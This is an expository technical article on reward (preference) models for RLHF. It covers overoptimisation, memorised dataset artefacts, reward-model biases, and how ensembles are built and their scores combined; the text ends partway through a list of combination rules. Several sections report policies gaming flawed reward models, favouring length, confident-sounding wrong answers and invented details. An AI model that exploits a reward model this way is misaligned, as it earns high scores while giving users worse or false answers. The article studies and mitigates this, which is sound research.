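# Ensembles and feature priors for preference models: how they reduce overfitting to preference data, and when they help

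## How preference models are trained, used and tested

A preference model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, higher for responses that people would prefer. Most of the literature calls it a reward model. Developers of chat assistants use it in place of human judges because people cannot rate every response a language model produces during training. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit the preference model to a fixed set of human comparisons. They then train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score well.

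Because a preference model is trained on a fixed dataset, it can overfit, learning patterns that hold only in that dataset. A policy trained to get high scores from the model will then learn to exploit those patterns. Researchers have tried two broad kinds of remedy. Ensembles combine the scores of several preference models, while feature priors build in assumptions about which features of a response should affect its score.

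### From comparisons to a score

The data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator marked as better. The annotator may be a person or, in many newer datasets, another language model. People often disagree about which response is better. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives 60 to 75% as the typical rate of agreement between human annotators.

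Developers rarely build the network from scratch. They start from a pretrained language model, the backbone, whose last layer turns an internal vector into probabilities for the next word. They remove that layer and put a scoring layer in its place, which maps the same vector to a single number. Coste and colleagues did this to open models of 14 million, 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters and ended up with preference models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. (In the smallest, half the parameters had sat in the layer they threw away.)

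A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the annotators' choices. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If one response scores 1.5 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1, and the model gives the higher-scoring response a 0.73 probability of winning. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing preference models that estimate their own uncertainty, writes this loss as the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over the dataset. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if they chose the other.

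The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Two separately trained preference models need not share a zero point, which matters when combining their scores. The loss also never quite reaches zero. It is 0.31 for a difference of 1, 0.05 for a difference of 3, and 0.007 for a difference of 5. Training can therefore always reduce the loss a little by using any feature of the text that widens the margin on a pair the model already ranks correctly.

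### Two uses of the score

The simplest way to use a preference model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy, scores each with the preference model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but changes the distribution of responses that users see. Researchers measure the change by the KL divergence, which is the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

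For best-of-n the literature uses a closed formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the policy can be derived by ranking responses. Each possible response has a quantile u, the share of the policy's responses that score no higher. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of n draws it has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which equals log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 16, this is about 1.84 nats. Because the growth is logarithmic, large divergences require many draws. Reaching about 6 nats takes n = 1,000, and about 10 nats takes n = 60,000.

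The ranking argument assumes that no response is sampled twice. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed that the formula is in general an upper bound on the true divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, the formula's value increases without limit, but the true divergence stays below log 2, about 0.69 nats. The error is small for long free-form text, where any exact response is very improbable, but it could matter for short answers.

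Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which nudges the policy in small steps towards responses with high scores. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, so that the policy π receives

r(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become more likely than it was at the start loses some of its score. Beirami and colleagues give the policy that would be optimal under this objective: its probabilities are proportional to π₀(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β). That expression shows how much hangs on the scores. With β = 0.05, which is within the range that Coste and colleagues tried, one extra point of score multiplies a response's relative odds by e^20, nearly half a billion. Real training stops far short of the optimum, but an undeserved point of score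 is clearly no small matter.

### Overoptimisation and the gold-model experiment

As developers optimise a policy against a fixed preference model, the true quality of its responses usually improves for a while and then stalls or falls. This is called overoptimisation. Measuring it with human judges takes a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" preference model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" preference models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Then they optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed. The models are very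 small by present standards, but this design is now the usual one.

Gold scores rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves described the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α gives the early rate of improvement, and β gives the rate at which overoptimisation reduces it. (This β is unrelated to the penalty strength above.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero gain at d = α/β. Since KL is d squared, the gain reaches zero at four times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where the curve still held.

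They also suggested what the coefficients mean. If a proxy score were just true quality plus independent noise, selecting on it would partly select for noise, but under fairly mild assumptions the gold score would never decline. Such noise can therefore explain a low α but not the fall in the gold score. They attributed the fall mainly to the policy's drift towards responses unlike those in the training data, where the proxy's learned associations no longer hold. In their example, longer answers were always better in the dataset, so the proxy keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps.

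Larger proxies did better, and α and β changed smoothly with parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, and the improvement came from a smaller β. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one, while one pass over four times as much data did substantially better. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL.

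In these runs, the KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier, as stopping training early would have done, but didn't raise the gold score at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues eliminated overoptimisation of a single preference model with a KL penalty of 0.2, but this significantly reduced final quality.

One gap in the 2022 work was a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They first prove a bound in a stylised setting where response qualities are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation s. With M comparisons, a KL budget of K, and a fraction p of all responses relevant to any given prompt, no policy can gain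 more than

s·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The limiting factor is the KL budget or the preference data, whichever is scarcer. In practice, the KL budget should grow like the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a larger budget makes overoptimisation more likely.

In the experiments, the peak gold gain rose linearly with √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the 0.6-billion proxy under best-of-n. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse (0.571 and 0.803). Log M fitted that proxy almost as well (0.990), and only the larger proxies separated it from √(log M). Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts, and larger datasets had more kinds of prompt as well as more comparisons. The peak is also the best point in hindsight, which a developer without a gold model cannot identify. √(log M) grows slowly, from 2.5 at 600 comparisons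 to 3.6 at 300,000. If extra data helps at that rate, there is a strong reason to look for information from another source.

### Regularisation and priors

Regularisation is any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. One such technique is to end training early, which is why developers have traditionally made only one pass over preference data. This custom may be too cautious. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 preference models, and of the best models for each of eighteen combinations of backbone and data, eight had made two passes. Another common technique adds a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the squared weights, so that the model uses a large weight only where it reduces the rest of the loss by more than it increases the penalty.

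A prior is an assumption that a model carries before it sees the data. The squared penalty turns out to be one. Suppose that, before looking at any comparison, one believes each weight w to be a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Bayes' rule makes the probability of the weights given the data proportional to the probability of the data given the weights, times the prior. Take the negative logarithm. The data term becomes the summed cross-entropy loss. The Gaussian, which is proportional to e^(−w²/2τ²), becomes w²/2τ² for each weight. Finding the most probable weights therefore means minimising

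summed loss + (1/2τ²) × sum of squared weights,

which is the penalised loss with λ = 1/2τ². A strong penalty and a firm belief in small weights are the same thing. The equivalence covers only the single most probable setting of the weights; the spread of plausible settings around it is extra information that the penalty throws away. *RewardUQ* includes a variant that penalises squared distance from the initial weights, and the same algebra makes that a Gaussian centred on the starting point.

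In a toy example, the preference model has one feature, length, and the preferred response is one unit longer in each of ten comparisons. Without such a prior, the loss keeps falling as the weight grows, so no finite weight is best. With a prior of τ = 1, the best weight is about 1.6, and the model gives the longer response an 84% chance of winning. With the same prior and a thousand comparisons that all favor the longer response, the weight rises to 5.2 and the probability to 99.5%.

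That is the right behaviour if length is a real reason for the preference. If length only happened to correlate with good answers in this dataset, the penalty only delays the mistake, because it treats a weight on length the same as a weight on factual accuracy. A better prior has to distinguish between features, for example by listing which properties may count or by specifying whether some of them should raise or lower the score.

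### Testing a preference model

The easiest test to run is held-out accuracy. Developers set some preference pairs aside before training and count how often the finished model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing would score 50%, and even a flawless model would score only 75% if a quarter of the labels were wrong.

This test most easily misses shortcuts, which are features that correlate with preference in the dataset without being a reason for it. The held-out pairs come from the same collection as the training pairs and usually contain the same shortcuts. For example, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* that a model can memorise which language model wrote a response. Accuracy also counts every error equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, some errors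 do no harm in training. A wrong score hardly affects the outcome if the policy almost never produces the response. An undeservedly low score for a mediocre but likely response can even help, because the policy may otherwise settle on that response. When they weighted errors by harm, accuracy usually correlated better with the results of RLHF in real language models, though the correlation could still be weak.

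Public benchmarks test preference models on someone else's data instead of the developer's own held-out pairs. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 as a harder successor to RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties", where several answers are equally right, as when a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and the team checked for overlap with twenty common evaluations. In every domain except ties, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, and the preference model must score the right one highest.

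Scores on RewardBench 2 averaged about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The best model in the 2025 table reached 84.1% overall but 66.3% on precise instructions. Unseen prompts may explain part of the drop, but the format also changed to a choice among four answers, and some of the new domains are harder. A model that ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time will rank it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors are independent, so the format alone could account for most of such a drop. Scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained themselves, which is better evidence of tuning to the old benchmark.

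The benchmark predicts results well for best-of-n but much less well for PPO. Malik and colleagues had 113 preference models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven tasks, and the average result correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87. They also ran PPO with 17 preference models. Very poor preference models gave poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similarly good policies. Preference models, including some of the benchmark's top scorers, often failed to improve the policy at all when their backbone came from a different model line than the policy's. Malik and colleagues advise copying the recipe of a good preference model and retraining it in one's own setup.

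*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also found that, among the top models at the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. *R-Align* (2026) reports a starker case, in which the same policy was trained separately with two preference models that write out their judgements as text and have similar benchmark accuracy. The score rose steadily during training in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this difference between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap".

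A gold model avoids the problem by measuring quality throughout optimisation, which is why Coste and colleagues adopted the design to test ensembles. But anything the gold model gets wrong about people's preferences is treated as correct, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their study. They add that results from this setup may not carry over to human labels, because preference models may be too similar to one another. Their gold model and proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, though Aouad and colleagues at least used different families for the two. Noise-free labels also make the proxies look better than they are, so Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of theirs.

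The remaining option is to have the final responses compared by an independent judge, either a person or a strong language model that was not involved in the training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate preference model, and used GPT-4's verdicts instead of gold scores. The curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, which suggests that the rise and fall is not specific to gold models. But a judge can have the same weaknesses as the preference model under test. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared preference models of different sizes by training policies against them and scoring those policies on ArenaHard, a benchmark judged by a language model. The policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter preference model improved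 its score mainly by writing longer answers. When scores were corrected for style, the policy trained against the largest preference model, with 72 billion parameters, scored highest, and its response lengths had stayed much more stable during training.

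## What preference models overfit to

To find out which patterns preference models pick up, Verhoeven and colleagues measured how much better the models do on each preference pair after training on it. They then examined what the pairs with a large difference have in common.

### Counterfactual memorisation

The counterfactual memorisation of a preference pair is the probability that a model ranks the pair correctly when it was in the training data, minus the probability when it was not:

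CM = E[ P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) | pair in training ] − E[ P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) | pair not in training ].

P is the Bradley–Terry probability that a model assigns to the annotator's choice, and E is an average over training runs. If models trained on a pair assign that choice an average probability of 0.95, and models not trained on it assign 0.45, the pair's CM is 0.5. A CM near zero is ambiguous because the pair may be easy for every model or hard for every model, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two terms separately.

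They used two datasets, PRISM and COMMUNITY. In PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries talked to language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100, which gives 57,900 preference pairs. First-turn responses came from a pool of 21 models, and later responses came from whichever model had won the first turn. In the part of COMMUNITY they used, 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States picked the best of four responses, all written by the same model, which gives 137,000 pairs. A preference model can therefore gain from recognising which model wrote a response only in PRISM.

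For each dataset, they drew 25 training subsets and trained a preference model on each, with Llama-3.2-1B as the backbone. Each pair appeared in 20 of the 25 subsets. They left out whole users at a time so that a model could not learn a left-out user's taste from that user's other choices. They deliberately overfitted the models by training each for three passes over its data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one. By the end of training, that accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY.

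The models ranked most pairs correctly whether or not they had trained on them, and pairs with a high CM were rare. To explain the differences between pairs, the researchers annotated each response with 84 features, such as length, emotional tone and refusal, and added the datasets' records about users and models. A small neural network predicted each pair's results from these features. It explained 39% of the variance in CM on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY. The researchers used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to calculate the average contribution of each group of features. The contributions below have no natural unit and are useful only for comparison.

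| Feature group | PRISM, pair seen | PRISM, pair unseen | COMMUNITY, pair seen | COMMUNITY, pair unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of human preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Attributes of the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

### Easy pairs, dataset artefacts and rules of thumb

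Ideally a preference model would handle obvious comparisons by general rules and memorise only the difficult ones. Verhoeven and colleagues found the opposite. In PRISM, the more strongly a user preferred one response, the more reliably the models ranked that pair correctly after training on it. On unseen pairs, the strength of the preference made almost no difference except at the extremes. The training loss for PRISM included a term for the user's stated margin, which may have contributed. But the loss for COMMUNITY had no such term, and the pattern appeared there too. (COMMUNITY has no ratings, so the researchers estimated the margin from prompts that several users had answered.)

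Verhoeven and colleagues' explanation is that a model can safely lower the Bradley–Terry loss by widening the score gap on easy pairs. This explanation is incomplete. The slope of the loss at a score difference of d has size σ(−d), which is 0.05 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by 3 points and 0.73 for one that it ranks wrongly by 1 point. Each hard pair therefore has more influence on the weights than each easy one. The easy pairs could still have more influence overall if their gradients point in a similar direction while those of the hard pairs cancel out, which seems plausible where users disagree with one another. Verhoeven and colleagues didn't test this, and they list the role of the loss as a priority for further work.

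In PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote a response contributed more to CM than any other group of features (0.45, against 0.25 for the margin). The preference models' inputs didn't include this identity, so they must have relied on the response's style. Users liked some of the 21 models better than others, and the preference models' average scores put them in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. Inferring which model wrote a response is therefore a good way to predict preferences within PRISM. When a user preferred the response of a usually weaker model, however, accuracy was moderately lower for pairs in the training data and much lower for pairs outside it. Identifying the model also doesn't help compare two responses from the same model, which best-of-n sampling requires.

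In COMMUNITY, which has only one writer, the artefact came from recruitment. The preference models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second recruitment wave, though their English and topics did not differ noticeably from other people's. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised this trait of the users, which they could only have inferred from the prompts and choices. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that the second-wave users chose less consistently. Models could then memorise the choices they had seen but not predict unseen ones, and CM would be high, as it would be with random labels.

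Length and complexity mattered about twice as much on unseen pairs as on seen ones. On unseen pairs, the models tended to give the longer or more complex response a higher score, and they had to memorise the cases where people preferred the shorter one. They also ranked unseen pairs well when users preferred an answer to a refusal, but had to memorise the cases where users preferred the refusal. A second analysis, using features learned from the data, gave a similar result for PRISM, where the preferred response in the pairs with the highest CM was often very short, sometimes a single word. There was no such clear division in COMMUNITY. These default rules probably matter more for overoptimisation than the memorised exceptions, because they determine the scores of unseen responses.

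These findings are all correlational, so a feature that predicts memorisation may not cause it. The estimates for unseen pairs are noisy because each comes from only five models that were not trained on that pair. The backbone is also small. A reduced rerun with 3 billion parameters gave strongly correlated results, with slightly more memorisation and hardly any improvement on unseen pairs, but Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about backbones above 10 billion. Their three training passes probably exaggerate memorisation compared with normal practice, but they trained only a small set of added weights, about 2% of the total, which earlier research suggests leads to less memorisation than training the whole network.

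### Regressing scores on named features

Repeating this analysis for a finished preference model would mean training it many times over. It is cheaper to take the model's scores and regress them on features of the text. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with a dataset of 160,800 pairs that Anthropic had collected to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were "target" features, which the dataset was meant to teach, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features that a model might pick up by accident. The regression was

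r(t) = α + Σ β_f · t_f + ε,

where t_f is 1 if text t has feature f and 0 otherwise. The constant α is separate for each pair and absorbs the effect of the prompt. Each coefficient β_f gives the points of score that go with a feature when the others stay the same.

Revel and colleagues compared two versions of an OpenAssistant preference model with 435 million parameters, an earlier one trained only on other data and a later one also trained on Anthropic's dataset. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the one for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, still more than a third of the coefficient for harmlessness. Training on the dataset therefore mostly had its intended effect, and the reward for eloquence came from somewhere else. The later version ranked 26% of the dataset's pairs wrongly despite having trained on them, including 8% that the earlier version had ranked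 correctly.

The researchers tested the effect of style more directly by having another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone with the same meaning. Agreement with the human labels dropped by 3 percentage points. Only changes in sentiment had a significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the preferred text became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected text became more positive. These effects are small, but they are better evidence of influence than the coefficients. The labels assigned by a language model sometimes changed when a different model did the labeling, and the researchers had to choose the list of spoilers beforehand.

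Editing one property at a time also shows that preference models can be biased either for or against length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five preference models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A model without length bias would rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often with or without padding. An older OpenAssistant model did no better than chance at normal length but usually ranked the padded answer first. Several newer models instead marked down correct answers for being long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. The preference for longer answers found in the memorisation study therefore doesn't hold for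 preference models in general.

The bias towards confidence was more uniform, with all five models significantly favouring a wrong answer stated directly over the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer contained the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

### Searching for unknown biases

All these tests start from a suspected bias. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to propose candidates. One language model reads sampled responses with their scores and lists attributes that seem more common among the high scorers. Another edits responses to add or remove each attribute, changing as little else as possible. The preference model scores both versions, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the one it considers better. An attribute counts as a bias if it raises the average score but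 the judge picks the version with it less than half the time. The search keeps the most promising attributes, generates variations on them and repeats. At the end, the remaining candidates must still qualify as biases on new prompts and with three different editing models.

Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. It produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics they tried, and 10 of these passed a final test on unseen prompts. The oddest was putting three spaces between words in answers about politics. This candidate came from a single sampled response with a typo. Spelling errors and doubled words lowered the score, but extra spacing raised it. A more worrying candidate was adding plausible invented details when asked about events that never happened. This raised the score by 2.5 points, although the judge preferred the invented version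 only 16% of the time.

Some biases appeared only on one kind of prompt. Formatting an answer as a list made almost no difference across a broad mixture of prompts (0.02 points) but added 2.3 points when users asked for a how-to guide. A regression over a whole dataset could easily miss such a bias.

The search can also miss biases. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a preference model, the first step found them most often when only some of the sampled responses had the attribute. Their results cover a single family of preference models and depend on one judge. A bias in the score also doesn't always become a bias in the policy, because the policy may never produce the attribute, such as triple spaces. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a later search that used 50 response pairs scored by a different preference model. It found six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration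 and polished language, and fine-tuning on data aimed at them improved results on two tests of bias.

### Private and shared errors

Whether an ensemble can help with any of these faults depends on whether its members all have the same fault. Suppose that several preference models come from independent runs of one training procedure, with scores on a common scale. The score of model i can be written as

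r_i(x, y) = q(x, y) + s(x, y) + e_i(x, y).

Here q is the true quality of the response. The shared error s is the average error over all the models that the procedure could produce, and the private error e_i is the rest of model i's error. Private errors average to zero by definition. For instance, when models trained on the same data with different random seeds disagree on a response, all of that disagreement is private error.

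Averaging k models gives q + s + (e₁ + … + e_k)/k. The runs are independent, so if each private error has variance v, the expected squared error is

s² + v/k.

With s = 1 and v = 1, a single model has an expected squared error of 2. Five models bring it down to 1.2 and a hundred to 1.01, but no number of models brings it below 1.

Other ways of combining the scores have the same problem. Taking the lowest score, for example, gives q + s plus the lowest private error. Because q and s enter every member's score only as a sum, the scores can't distinguish a response with quality 3 and a shared error of 2 from one with quality 5 and no shared error. A cautious rule might still help if the members disagree most on responses where the shared error is also large, since it would lower those scores because of the disagreement, without identifying the shared error.

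Which errors the members share depends on how they differ. If they differ only in seed, they share every error that comes from the data or the backbone. Training them on different subsets only partly stops them from sharing errors that come from the quirks of individual pairs. If the 25 models trained on one of the datasets in the memorisation study formed an ensemble, each pair would still have been in the training data of 20 of them, so a pair with probabilities of 0.95 when seen and 0.45 when unseen would average 0.85. The ensemble would also keep the preference for length, which was clear in the results for unseen pairs even though those results were already averages over five models.

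Preference models built on the same backbone share errors even when the data are good. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading preference models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma models to words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had trained a model on each backbone with the same preference data, and the Llama model's top answer was a form of "Freedom", while the Gemma model's was a form of "Love". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the original language models, and in preference models they trained themselves on both backbones with identical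 data and settings.

An ensemble built entirely on Llama would share this leaning. If the ensemble mixed Llama and Gemma models, some of the error would no longer be common to all members, and averaging can reduce that part. But the result would be a compromise between the two backbones, which is not necessarily what people value. Similarly, combining the five models that Fein and colleagues tested might offset their opposite errors about length, but the ensemble would still favour confident answers because all five models do.

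Reducing an error that all members share requires information from outside the ensemble. This could be new human judgements, data collected in a different way, or an assumption about which features should count, such as those behind training methods that suppress a known shortcut. The tests described above also relied on outside information. Fein and colleagues knew which mathematical answers were correct, and Wang and colleagues had a separate judge.

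But the outside source may make the same mistakes. In the study by Revel and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses as equally helpful or harmless in 73% of the pairs. In the rest, its label matched the human label for 86% of the pairs that both versions of the preference model had ranked correctly, but for only 34% of those that both had ranked wrongly. Many of the human labels in this second group may have been mistakes. It's also possible that the language models shared a standard of helpfulness that the annotators did not, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the models' agreement alone.

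## How an ensemble is built and its scores combined

To build an ensemble, developers train several preference models that differ from one another, put their scores on a common scale, and choose a formula to combine them into one number. The practice is older than chat assistants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. The researchers usually trained three preference models on the answers and averaged the scores. They also used the ensemble to choose which clips to show people, by collecting ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and keeping those on which the three predictions varied most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

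### Making the members differ

The simplest way to get different members is to repeat the fine-tuning with another random seed. The seed sets the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order in which the model sees the comparisons, while the backbone, data and settings stay the same. Coste and colleagues built ensembles of five this way. They consider the extra fine-tuning inexpensive compared with pretraining a larger backbone, but the running costs multiply too, because every member has to score every response. Storage also adds up. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gives 9.34 gigabytes for one preference model with a 2-billion-parameter backbone and roughly 90 for ten. (Ten scoring layers on a single shared backbone take up hardly more space than one model, which is the idea behind most cheaper substitutes.)

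A new seed creates more diversity when more of the network starts out random. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that different seeds were enough to produce a diverse set of models in control tasks, where the seed initialised the whole network. In a preference model for language, the seed initialises only the scoring layer, which has 2,048 weights for the 2-billion-parameter backbone above. Fine-tuning can then change every layer, but all members start from the same backbone weights.

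Developers can also train each member on different data. For each member, Christiano and colleagues drew as many comparisons as the dataset contained, with replacement, so some were repeated and others left out. With N comparisons, the chance of missing a particular one is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows. Each member therefore learns from about 63% of the comparisons. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tossed a coin for each comparison and member to decide whether to count the comparison twice or leave it out, so each member saw about half the data. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a recommender system, assigns training batches to the members in turn.

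Resampling takes no extra training compute, but it makes each member worse. Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset because training on less data raises validation loss and worsens performance. Repeating some of the remaining comparisons is unlikely to make up for the missing ones, since extra passes over the same data had no effect on the gold score in experiments by Gao and colleagues. Resampling is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the members' errors different enough to outweigh the increase in their size. It also doesn't remove shortcuts that are present throughout the dataset.

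Changing the backbone takes the most compute. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in the pretraining seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each backbone with five seeds, which gave 25 preference models per size and task.

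These 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they shared a backbone and 40% if they didn't, compared with 6% for random picks. With 64 summaries to choose from, they agreed 43% and 26% of the time, respectively.

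Preference models that share a backbone can overestimate the same summaries. When a model picked the summary it scored highest out of 64, its own score for that summary averaged 2.88. Models with the same backbone but a different fine-tuning seed gave the same summary 2.63 on average, and models with a different backbone gave it 2.35. Changing the fine-tuning seed thus revealed about 0.25 points of overestimation, and changing the backbone revealed another 0.28. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed cannot average out that additional 0.28.

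Few developers could afford to pretrain a modern backbone five times. Eisenstein and colleagues released their fifteen backbones, but these are small by today's standards. Fine-tuning public backbones from different developers, such as Llama and Gemma, is a cheaper way to get the same kind of diversity. These backbones will differ in more than their seeds, and some may be worse than others.

### Putting the scores on one scale

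Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, each member's zero point is arbitrary, and it can even vary from prompt to prompt. If r(x, y) is a solution, so is

r(x, y) + C(x),

where C(x) can be any number that depends on the prompt but not on the response. One member might score the responses to a prompt around 2 and another around −8, even if they agree perfectly about which responses are better and by how much.

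Adding a constant to all of a preference model's scores for a prompt doesn't affect best-of-n sampling with that model, because all n responses answer the same prompt. It also doesn't affect ranking by an ensemble's average score, since the members' constants shift every response's average by the same amount. But a rule that uses the lowest or middle score may select a member because of its constant, and a rule that penalises disagreement may count differences between constants as disagreement about quality.

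Models in an ensemble can score the same response very differently. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that the median variance across ten independently trained models was above 3.81 on every dataset, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 2 points. The paper also reports the variance of the difference between a pair's two scores, which is the better measure of real disagreement because any constant a model adds to both scores cancels.

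Eisenstein and colleagues remove the ambiguity during training by adding a centring penalty. Written as a loss to minimise, the training objective becomes the average over the dataset of

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) + η·( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )².

The added term is the square of the sum of the pair's two scores, and η is a small positive weight, 0.01 in their experiments. Suppose a member scores the preferred response 3 and the other 1. The first term is 0.13 and the penalty is 0.01 × 4² = 0.16. If the scores were 1 and −1, the first term would still be 0.13 but the penalty would be zero. Training therefore pushes the sum of the two scores towards zero, which it can do without narrowing the gap between them. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook.

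Standardising each member's scores over a whole dataset, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, is not an adequate replacement for the centring penalty. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that this leaves a member's offsets on individual prompts in place. Christiano and colleagues normalised their three members separately before averaging them, which made sense because each experiment had just one task and therefore one free constant, but many prompts mean many constants. The centring penalty works prompt by prompt, though on new prompts it relies on the network having generalised. In best-of-n sampling, developers could remove the constants exactly by subtracting each member's average score over the n responses to the prompt. Models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a statement is factual, have no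 free constant.

### Combination rules

Write r₁, …, r_K for the K members' centred scores for one response, and r̄ for their mean. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues between them tested five rules:

- mean: r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_K)/K
- median: the middle score when the scores are in order
- minimum: the lowest of r₁, …, r_K
- mean minus a multiple of the variance: r̄ − λ·V, where V = (1/K)·Σ(r_i − r̄)²
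- mean minus the standard deviation: r̄ − √V

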